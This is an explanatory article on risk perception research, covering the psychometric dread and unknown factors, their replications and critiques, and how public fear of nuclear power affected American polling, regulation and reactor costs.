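# How the Public Perceives AI Risk Compared with Earlier Feared Technologies

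## How do researchers measure which technologies people fear?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how dangerous people judge things to be, and why. Its basic quantity is that judgment, called perceived risk, as distinct from the risk estimated from accident statistics or by specialists. The field took shape in the 1970s, when nuclear power was the standard example of a technology that worried the public far more than the experts. Psychologists and pollsters have since asked similar questions about genetically modified food, nanotechnology and, recently, artificial intelligence. Large particle colliders have also caused public alarm.

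Laypeople and experts can rank the same risks very differently. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes the best-known case. Four groups in the United States ranked the same 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) with their spouses, college students, members of a business and professional group called the Active Club, and experts. Nine of the 30 items are enough to show the pattern.

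| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth, one place below railroads. The expert-public gap also ran the other way, with the experts much more worried than the League about X-rays, surgery and swimming. Lay people disagreed with each other too. The Active Club ranked nuclear power only eighth, so "the public" in this literature always means the particular group surveyed.

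Lay people consider more than annual deaths when they judge risk. *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared risk judgements for 25 of the 30 items with technical estimates of annual deaths. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, where 1 would be a perfect match, so experts judged risk more or less by the yearly death toll. It was 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Not knowing the death tolls doesn't fully explain these lower correlations, because, as Slovic and colleagues point out, lay people who estimated annual deaths directly gave figures somewhat like the technical ones.

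One factor in how people rated nuclear power was the prospect of a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the official American estimate at the time, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later cancers, and its chance in any one year at about one in two million. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of nuclear power's excess perceived risk to this expectation of disaster. But disaster plays only a small part in most of the other hazards on the list, so their ratings needed a more general explanation.

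### Thirty hazards, nine scales, two factors

The method for measuring which technologies people fear came out of a disagreement with the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 Starr asked "how safe is safe enough?" and looked for the answer in the risks that society already tolerated. Starr assumed that trial and error had brought risks and benefits roughly into balance, so historical data would show how much risk was acceptable. From those data, Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

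Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted the assumption, so in a 1978 study that took Starr's question as its title, they asked people directly. In their approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on a fixed set of scales, and the researcher uses the ratings to work out what makes a hazard feel dangerous.

The original study asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 hazards ranging from swimming and power mowers to handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with wording as close to the original as they could, and they describe the procedure in full.

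Some participants judged only the risks of each item, and others judged only the benefits. Those judging risk ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the lowest. All participants then said whether each item's present level of risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what multiple it should change. Finally, they rated the risks on nine seven-point scales, each covering one quality that researchers suspected made a risk feel worse. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", but said it was no more so than voting on nuclear power or highway safety.

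Two hazards from the repeat study, run in 2013, illustrate what the scales measure. The last column gives the average across all 30 items.

| Scale | A rating of 1 | A rating of 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Immediacy | immediate death | delayed death | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.59 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 | 2.99 |
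| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | 5.97 | 4.10 | 3.19 |
| Dread | calm | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 4.16 |

Nuclear power and motor vehicles differ most on dread, where nuclear power scored 2.72 points higher. They differ least on scientific knowledge, since participants thought scientists understood reactors about as well as they understood cars. Participants saw reactors as different because an accident could kill many people at once and those exposed could do little to save themselves. Nuclear power scored 64 on overall perceived risk and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every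 year. Only 33 people supplied those two scores, so the exact size of the difference deserves little weight.

Nine numbers for every hazard are awkward to think with, and many of them repeat each other. Across the 30 items in 2013, hazards that people rated as unknown to those exposed also tended to come out as unknown to science (a correlation of 0.85), and dread went with fatal consequences (0.75). Factor analysis is a statistical technique for exploiting this kind of overlap. It looks for a small number of underlying scores, the factors, from which one can approximately rebuild all nine ratings. With two factors, and with every scale put on a common footing, the model is:

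rating of a hazard on a scale ≈ (a₁ × hazard's score on factor 1) + (a₂ × hazard's score on factor 2)

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the scale's loadings. In this kind of analysis, a loading is the correlation between the scale and a factor, so a loading near 1 or −1 means that the two carry nearly the same information. The average of a factor's nine squared loadings is the share of all the variation that the factor accounts for.

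In the 2013 data, the dread factor loads most strongly on gut-level dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and killing many at once (0.85), and less strongly on fatal consequences (0.67) and involuntary exposure (0.65). It explains 37 percent of the variance in the nine characteristics. The other factor, usually called the unknown factor, explains 47 percent. It loads most strongly on whether a risk is unknown to those exposed (0.98), new (0.88), unknown to science (0.85) and delayed (0.83). A third factor would have added only 6 percent, so two seemed enough.

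In the original 1978 data, the larger factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation and combined the unknown qualities of a risk with involuntary exposure, lack of control and a fair amount of dread. The smaller factor accounted for 21 percent and mostly reflected whether the consequences were fatal. Fischhoff and colleagues called them "Technological Risk" and "Severity". The now familiar pair, dread risk and unknown risk, emerged in follow-up studies, some of which used longer lists of hazards and scales.

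Slovic presented the best-known of those in *Perception of risk* (1987), a *Science* article that used 18 characteristics instead of nine to map 81 hazards, with dread on one axis and the unknown on the other. Radioactive waste, reactor accidents and DNA technology score high on both. Nerve gas, large dams and coal mining accidents score high on dread, but people regard them as well understood. People regard microwave ovens and water chlorination as poorly understood but do not dread them. Bicycles and power mowers score low on both axes.

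A hazard's position on the map was related to what people wanted done about it, and dread was the more important of the two factors. The higher a hazard's dread score, the higher people judged its risk to be, the more they wanted that risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to reduce it. Experts' judgements of risk were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map. Some disputes over regulation may therefore be about what "risk" means, with one side counting expected deaths and the other counting several other things as well.

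The unknown factor also helps predict how people interpret accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 university students to imagine, for each of 30 hazards, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning that similar or worse events might follow. An accident or disclosure that people take as such a warning is called a signal event, and its effects can go well beyond its direct harm. The warning ratings correlated 0.71 with the unknown factor, 0.58 with the dread factor, and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn nothing new about buses from a fatal skid on ice, but a minor accident with a technology they dread and feel they do not understand suggests to them that the people in charge may not understand it either.

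### What held up in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 83 Americans, dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, and analysed the other 75. The sample was more varied than a chapter of the League of Women Voters, but it leaned Democratic (52 percent, compared with 31 percent nationally).

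People ranked the hazards in nearly the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The rank correlation was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefits. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were judged among the riskiest, and food colouring and vaccinations among the least risky. This is a strong result given that the two samples were small and so different. It also suggests that perceived risk doesn't mostly depend on the week's news, although the news does seem to have some effect. General aviation and handguns were rated much more as hazards that kill many people at once in 2013 than in 1978, and Fox-Glassman and Weber note that an airliner crash in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida had happened that summer.

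Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power became better known but not much less dreaded. In 1978 it was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on the unknown factor, but it still drew extreme ratings for dread and catastrophe. This comparison covers one hazard in two small samples, and the two researchers treat such shifts as rough and qualitative.

Other 1978 findings did not replicate in 2013, including one that bears directly on regulation. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two halves of the sample). In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, yet participants on average found that level acceptable. They wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer but nuclear power only two and a half times safer,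 even though they had rated nuclear power as more dangerous. They also called 66 percent of the risks acceptable, up from 40 percent in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber think many of the hazards had probably become safer, partly through regulation. The League members surveyed in 1978 may also have been harder to satisfy.

The results for the unknown factor were also odd. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict perceived risk, a step up in dread raised it by about 4.4 points, while an equal step towards the unknown lowered it by about 4.5. The hazards that people thought most dangerous tended to be both dreaded and well understood, like handguns and fire fighting. By contrast, in a separate analysis of all nine scales together, newer hazards scored as riskier when the other eight scales were held constant. Controllable hazards also scored as riskier in that analysis, which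 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the literature. These individual coefficients are probably fragile, because the regression used nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards.

### A thousand hazards

Thirty hazards is a small sample for a general account of what people fear, and the researchers had chosen all of them. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) addressed both problems in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* by building a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms. They started with 10,351 English nouns and verbs, then used human votes and computer measures of word similarity to select 1,004 that people could plausibly understand as a risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were on a scale from −100 to 100, and a different group of 2,360 rated them on the nine classic scales.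 Data collection ended in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

If the same person rates both the dread and the riskiness of pesticides, some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent. Using separate groups avoided this problem. The nine average ratings still accounted for 81.8 percent of the variation in average perceived risk when the model was tested on items that were not used to fit it.

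The results gave less support to the two-factor map. A dread-like dimension emerged clearly and correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. It did not fully match the unknown factor, because newness and lack of knowledge were tied at least as closely to the dread-like dimension. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the division into dread and unknown may be too simple for a long enough list of hazards.

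They also found that adding data on which words people associate with each hazard raised the share of variation explained from about 82 percent with the nine scales alone to about 91 percent. The extra information concerned emotional tone and how common and familiar the word is. Slovic and colleagues had anticipated this weakness in the scales. People will answer on whatever scales a researcher supplies, whether or not they would have thought of those qualities themselves. In rating studies, people express concern for future generations when given a scale for it, but nobody mentioned it in a study with open-ended questions about industrial facilities.

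### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the method's sharpest critic. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) estimated that the psychometric model explains only around 20 percent of the variation in raw data. This mostly doesn't contradict the 82 percent from Basel, because the two figures measure different things.

The Basel figure is about averages. Hussain and colleagues took each hazard's mean ratings over many people and tested whether hazards with a high mean for dread also had a high mean for risk. Averaging removes almost everything peculiar to one person, such as careless answers, a habit of avoiding extreme numbers, or a family connection to a reactor. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true averages for dread and risk correlate at 0.9 across hazards, and individual ratings scatter around those averages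 with twice the spread of the averages themselves, independently on each scale. If a researcher pools the individual ratings, the correlation will be about 0.18. If the researcher first averages the ratings of 100 people for each hazard, it will be about 0.87. The same people, with the same psychology, would therefore produce a figure of 3 percent of variation explained with pooled ratings and 75 percent with averages.

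Slovic and colleagues went back to the ratings of 95 lay people to see whether their theory could also explain why two people disagree about the same hazard.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards (averages) | Within one hazard (mean of 30) | Within nuclear power | Within bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
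| Killing many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Dread helps explain why people on average fear reactors more than bicycles, but it is a poor guide to why one person fears reactors more than another does. The three psychologists called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals and gave reasons to expect a weak relationship. One is that if all respondents give nuclear power the same dread rating, those ratings cannot predict which of them think it riskiest. A 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people who were bound to disagree, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers. Among 367 respondents, many of the familiar relationships appeared even when nuclear power was considered alone.

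*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) confirms that averaging people's ratings inflates the relationships between the classic factors and perceived risk. However, most researchers who stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so it was unclear which change had weakened their results. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), finds that the classic factors may explain differences between people better than researchers had thought.

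The same distinction helps with a more recent challenge. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applies the nine measures to American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. The two factors did not hold together. Only five of the nine measures grouped consistently, with killing many at once, dread and fatal consequences in one group, and being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists in the other. Lack of control and involuntary exposure, which belong to the dread factor in most accounts, split off into a third factor in half of the cases. But factor analysis of a single hazard uses differences between people, while the classic map came from differences between hazards, so there was no guarantee that the two would look alike. The results instead challenge the habit of treating "dread" and "unknown" as fixed categories in people's minds that the standard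 questionnaire can measure for any new disease or technology.

### Dread, novelty and what is left

The distinction between averages and individuals does not answer all of Sjöberg's criticisms. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that researchers have replicated the classic findings many times with the same misleading methods, so the replications prove little. It also criticizes the factors themselves, arguing that novelty contributes little to perceived risk and that nobody has measured dread properly.

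The complaint about dread looks at least partly right. The standard item has respondents judge whether a risk is one that "people have learned to live with" or one for which people have great dread, so the question is about people in general rather than the respondent's own fear. *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) measured fear on a separate scale and found it only rather weakly related to perceived risk. A high dread score is therefore better read as a judgement that something is catastrophic, deadly and outside one's control than as a report of fear. Someone can give nuclear power a 7 for dread without being afraid of it. The score predicts average perceived risk under either reading, but it doesn't show that the public is in a panic.

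The evidence on novelty is mixed but leans towards Sjöberg's view. Newness showed almost no correlation with perceived risk in the 1978 study, and in 2013 the factor that includes newness predicted lower perceived risk. The Basel data link newness to the dread-like dimension, so calling it irrelevant would be too strong. Still, the common belief that people fear technologies because they are new has little support in the research that is supposed to have established it.

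Sjöberg proposed adding factors that the nine scales leave out. Including people's sense that a technology is unnatural or tampers with nature improved the predictions considerably. Sjöberg reports that another model, built on a person's general attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk and specific fears, explained well over 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the raw data, compared with 20 percent for the nine scales. That model may be circular, however, since a person who dislikes nuclear power may call it risky because of the dislike. Cultural Theory, a social explanation that traces fears to people's ways of life, explained only 5 to 10 percent. It influenced today's work on cultural cognition (the tendency to judge a risk in the way that fits one's values and group).

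*Rating the Risks* found no relation between expert judgements and any of the nine characteristics, which suggested that experts think about risk differently from the public. Sjöberg found instead that experts perceive risk much as the public does, at a similar level and with a similar structure, except that they give drastically lower ratings to the risks they are responsible for managing. If that is correct, a gap between nuclear engineers and everyone else over reactors could come partly from the engineers' knowledge and partly from their responsibility for the reactors, and a ranking exercise cannot separate the two.

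Most of this criticism does not rule out using the method to compare technologies. Why the public fears reactors more than X-rays is a question about averages across hazards, and the method has a good record on such questions. It has produced similar rankings 35 years apart and accurate predictions for hundreds of items that were not used to build the model. Catastrophe, dread and fatality have clustered together in nearly every data set, including the pandemic ones, where the rest of the scheme did not hold. The unknown factor has weaker support, and may be better at predicting how people will react to an accident than how dangerous they think a technology is beforehand. Nearly all of the evidence above comes from American or English-speaking respondents.

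The link between perceived risk and the wish for regulation is harder to judge. In the 1970s data, it was the most consistent relationship within single hazards, with a correlation of at least 0.20 for all but two of the 30, and it was very strong across hazards. In the 2013 averages, it almost disappeared. Safety rules for many of these hazards were still weak in the 1970s, and it would make sense for people to stop asking for action once they think someone has acted. Respondents in both decades could also demand strict regulation on a questionnaire without giving anything up.

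## What did fear of nuclear power do to its regulation?

The wish for stricter rules on nuclear power showed up in policy as well as in surveys. American voters, state legislatures and federal regulators all made reactors harder to build, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 Germany and Japan shut down reactors that were in good working order. But public fear caused by accidents does not fully explain the industry's decline, because some of the loss of public support, much of the rise in costs and the last American reactor order of the twentieth century all came before the first major accident.

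### Opinion before Three Mile Island

Nuclear power began with a lot of public goodwill. *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a Pacific Northwest Laboratory review of more than 100 surveys, cites a 1960 poll in which a slight majority of supporters wanted atomic power because it would bring "cheaper electricity". Danger was already the main objection, cited by 54 percent of opponents. But opponents made up less than a quarter of the public before 1970, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In national surveys from 1975 and 1976, about 60 percent of Americans supported nuclear power and 23 percent opposed it.

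Whether support for nuclear power fell during the 1970s depends on the question asked. The pollsters Cambridge Reports and Louis Harris regularly asked whether the country should build more nuclear plants. Rankin et al. (1981), in *Nuclear power and the public*, analysed both series and found no significant trend between 1975 and early 1979. About 54 percent were in favour, 28 percent were against and the rest were undecided. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, however, reports a decline in Harris's results, from three supporters for every opponent around 1976 to two by October 1978.

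These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Rankin et al. put support and opposition into a single index:

index of acceptability = 100 × percent in favour ÷ (percent in favour + percent opposed)

On this index, a ratio of three to one is 75 and two to one is 67. The Harris polls before the accident averaged 68.7, with a standard deviation of 7.8, so both ratios are within the normal variation. The apparent decline may just come from comparing a high poll result with an ordinary one.

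Support for a nuclear plant nearby fell. Pollsters asked people whether a nuclear plant would be all right with them if their area needed a new power plant.

| Year | All right | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 57% | 25% |
| 1975 | 55% | 32% |
| 1978 | 43% | 41% |
| 1980 | 28% | 63% |

By the summer before the accident, support for a local plant had dropped by 14 points and opposition had risen by 16. The pollsters changed the question's format after 1977, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But Harris found something similar in October 1978, when 56 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent favoured one. Rankin et al. warn that people who object to a reactor within five miles might object just as much to an aluminium smelter. A general dislike of nearby industry probably doesn't explain the trend, though, because people became more willing to accept a local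 coal plant over the same years. Many Americans seem to have kept believing that the country needed reactors while becoming less willing to live near one.

### A small release with large consequences

In March 1979, poor maintenance, faulty equipment and operator errors caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose coolant, which destroyed part of its core. People nearby received far less radiation from the accident than they get in a year from natural and medical sources. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and he did not lift the advice until 9 April. Officials contradicted each other in public throughout.

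Three Mile Island became the standard example of a signal event. Slovic wrote in *Perception of risk* that nobody had died and that few if any later cancers were likely, yet no other accident in American history had been so costly to society. The usual explanation is social amplification, the process by which media, campaigners and institutions enlarge or shrink public concern about a hazard. People hear about most hazards from others who select and interpret the news, and the public's reactions then have effects of their own.

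Nearly everyone heard about the accident. In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent rejected the view that it was a freak occurrence, and in a poll of the Washington area, 52 percent thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. Majorities consistently believed that the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger. Public concern then encouraged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to order new safety studies and equipment. Investors became wary of utilities with reactors under construction, which raised those utilities' borrowing costs. OTA adds that the controversy may have discouraged talented young engineers. These effects reached even companies whose reactors had worked well.

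In 1982, some news accounts overstated the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident by a factor of 10,000. That November, someone leaked background material from a federal study of reactor sites, including an estimate that the worst accident in the worst weather at Salem, New Jersey, would kill 102,000 people within a year. The study estimated a 0.0002 percent chance of consequences that severe before 2000. The news accounts implied a 2 percent chance, which was the study's figure for a severe release of any kind, regardless of weather or wind direction.

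The accident also provided evidence about how often reactors fail, so the idea of amplification can mislead if it treats any reaction beyond the radiation dose as distortion. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the numerical risk estimates in the summary of the Reactor Safety Study. In 1982 a contractor, Science Applications, used the operating records of American reactors to argue that serious core damage was much more likely than that study had estimated. The industry's own safety institute replied that the contractor's figure was about 30 times too high and that the truth was closer to one accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. With 70 reactors, roughly the American number in 1979, the institute's figure implies one damaged core every 290 years, and the contractor's implies about one every decade. Since a core had just been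 damaged, someone who became more worried in April 1979 was not necessarily being irrational.

There were also good reasons to distrust the people in charge. Since 1973 the industry had argued that the chance of an emergency shutdown system failing was negligible, and the NRC had delayed a rule requiring extra equipment in case one failed. In February 1983 the shutdown system at the Salem plant failed twice in four days. But about 40 percent of Americans believed that a nuclear plant could explode like an atomic bomb, which is physically impossible. OTA concluded that people judged the possible consequences of a disaster fairly well but greatly overestimated its probability.

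### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the recovery

Three Mile Island immediately turned national opinion against building more nuclear plants, though part of the effect soon wore off. Just before the accident, Cambridge found 50 percent in favour of building more plants and 32 percent against. Shortly afterwards, it found 39 percent in favour and 44 percent against. Support then recovered to 46 percent, but opposition never returned to its old level. Opposition rose by more than support fell because many undecided people had formed an opinion. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports another Cambridge poll in which 42 percent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and an equal share said it had made no difference. Only about one in six wanted to close every plant for good.

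The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of American polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, identified two turning points in public opinion. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), he argues that Three Mile Island made a supportive public ambivalent and that the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine turned that ambivalence into firm opposition. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour.

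American support for nuclear power was already low before Chernobyl. OTA reports that by 1983 only about a third of Americans supported new plants and over half opposed them, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* puts support below 30 percent in the years before the accident. Opposition spiked in 1986, but much of the decline in support had happened gradually, without a new disaster to explain it, while electricity demand slowed and unfinished reactors ran far over budget.

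In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. American opposition to new plants spiked again, and 60 percent opposed a plant in their own community that month. Yet support for using nuclear energy for electricity, which Gallup has tracked since 1994, reached its lowest point five years later, even though no reactor had melted down in between. Common Dreams (2016) reports that support fell from 51 percent in 2015 to 44 percent in 2016, when opposition reached 54 percent, the first majority against nuclear energy in Gallup's series. Republicans accounted for much of the change. Their support fell from 68 to 53 percent.

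One possible reason is that oil and petrol had become very cheap. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) argues that most people pay little attention to nuclear power, and that opinion tracks how scarce energy seems more than how dangerous reactors seem. Surveys taken decades apart are consistent with this. In the 1970s, the belief that nuclear power could free the country from Arab oil predicted support for a nearby plant almost as well as beliefs about safety did. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with long ties to the nuclear industry, found more support among people who consider energy a serious problem.

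Support has since recovered on every question that pollsters ask regularly.

| Question | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Favour use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | 44% (2016) | 61% (2025) |
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 32% (2019) | 46% (2026) |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup) | 34% (2001) | 45% (2026) |

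Gallup's 61 percent is one point below the record set in 2010, the year before Fukushima. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025), Republicans are 17 points more favourable than Democrats, but both parties now lean towards new plants. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) finds that 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats want the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 percent in 2022. Pew took that survey a few weeks into a US military conflict with Iran that had pushed up petrol prices, so scarcity may have raised support here too.

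Many Americans are still reluctant to live near a reactor. Gallup (2026) found that 53 percent opposed a plant in their area in March 2026. Support varies a great deal between pollsters, so changes within one pollster's series are more trustworthy than any single number. Bisconti's 2026 figure for general support, for example, was 77 percent, with no undecided respondents.

Governments can also lead opinion. In France, opponents of new nuclear plants outnumbered supporters by 45 to 29 percent in 2020, but by 2024 supporters were ahead by 48 to 25. *Nuclear power Understanding public perspectives* (2026), from IPUR, a risk research institute in Singapore, connects this reversal with the French government's announcement of a large building programme. Europe also had a severe gas shortage in those years, so the announcement probably wasn't the only cause.

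### The same risks without the name

None of these polls can separate dislike of nuclear power from a belief that it kills many people. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tried to do so with an experiment in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, which asked 1,226 Americans to design the country's electricity supply for 2050. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants could combine wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, ordinary coal and coal with carbon capture, but had to meet all of the country's demand and cut the power sector's emissions by half.

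Everyone received the same risk statistics. Dove and Clark stress in *Public’s Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use* that these included the number of deaths in the worst accident each technology had ever caused. Averages alone would have hidden the feature of nuclear power that worries people most. Half of the participants also saw the names of the technologies, while the other half chose between unnamed sources.

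Participants who saw the names of the energy sources gave nuclear power a share of the electricity supply 6.6 percentage points smaller than participants who did not. The researchers estimate that dread leads people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. If both figures describe the same comparison, participants chose about 16.5 percent nuclear power when it was unnamed and about 10 percent when it was named. Nuclear power already supplied about a fifth of American electricity, so even participants who did not know which source was nuclear would have chosen slightly less of it than the country had.

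The result is good evidence that better safety statistics alone will not win people over, since these participants had the statistics in front of them. It is weaker evidence about the role of dread. The word "nuclear" also reminds people of radioactive waste, weapons and half-finished construction sites, most of which a table of deaths and environmental harm leaves out. Some participants may have marked nuclear power down for considered reasons rather than out of dread. It is also unclear how much this preference mattered in practice. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) comments that huge costs, rather than public fears, were the main obstacle to new American reactors at the time. That is probably right about 2019, but earlier fears may have helped make reactors so expensive.

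### How the rules tightened

Public opinion affected American reactors most directly through the states, which can veto a power plant on economic grounds even though the federal government regulates its safety. In 1976 seven states voted on proposals to halt new construction until reactors met conditions on safety, liability and waste. Voters rejected all seven, most by about two to one. But California's legislature had already passed a milder law to head off the state's referendum. The law banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

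Later campaigns did better. Oregon voters approved a similar restriction by 52 to 48 percent in 1980, and Massachusetts voters approved one by about two to one in 1982. By the time of OTA's report, utilities in ten states could not get a license for a new reactor until certain conditions were met, such as a clear demonstration of waste disposal. The country had no permanent repository for this waste, and still has none, so that condition amounted to a ban of unknown length. Voters were more lenient towards existing reactors. Maine voters rejected proposals to close the state's only nuclear plant in 1980 and 1982, apparently because they valued the cheap electricity.

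Federal rules tended to follow accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for seven hours and disabled one reactor's safety systems. The NRC later wrote detailed fire protection rules. After the Three Mile Island accident, it required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant, as well as better control rooms and operator training. These rules addressed actual failures, so calling them concessions to panic would be unfair.

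The new requirements were expensive, particularly for reactors under construction, where they could mean tearing out finished work. OTA thinks public concern after Three Mile Island encouraged these requirements and made nuclear power less attractive to utilities. But it also describes the requirements as partly a continuation of an environmental movement that began in the late 1960s and raised the price of coal plants too.

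### Why reactors became so expensive

Researchers usually compare reactors by their overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. Earlier studies focused on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s and covered only 26 percent of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

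Cost trends varied much more in the larger data set. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus argues that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States, where about a third of the fleet was under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and suffered long delays and soaring costs. This suggests that something about American conditions was responsible, since costs should have soared everywhere if reactors were bound to become more expensive as engineers learned more about their dangers. Regulation is an obvious candidate, but countries also differ in wages, the competence of their utilities and whether they build the same design repeatedly. The Breakthrough Institute campaigns for nuclear power, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care.

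Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the data are selective, that the study ignores problems with the French figures and that overnight costs leave out interest. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which its builder borrows at 8 percent and spends evenly over the construction period. With interest, the total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve. The objection about interest could help the case against regulation, because delay is one of the main ways in which rule changes make a reactor more expensive, and a study of overnight costs misses much of that increase.

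Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examines seven countries with 58 percent of all the reactors ever built, and finds that costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and the 1970s. American utilities placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978. Both changes came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so it is hard to blame the accident for them. Fear could still have contributed through the local opposition and environmental rules of those years. But electricity demand was also slowing, and OTA blames weak management by utilities for soaring costs at some plants.

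Lang concludes that the world gave up large benefits when the early progress stopped. The calculation depends on a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. With a learning rate of 20 percent, costs after five doublings are 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what they were. Small differences in the assumed rate therefore produce very large differences in estimated cost over several decades. The early reactors may not be a fair guide to that rate, because utilities ordered them before anyone had much experience of what could go wrong, and some of the later spending went on fixing the resulting problems. It seems plausible that the world lost a great deal, but any estimate of how much is close to guesswork.

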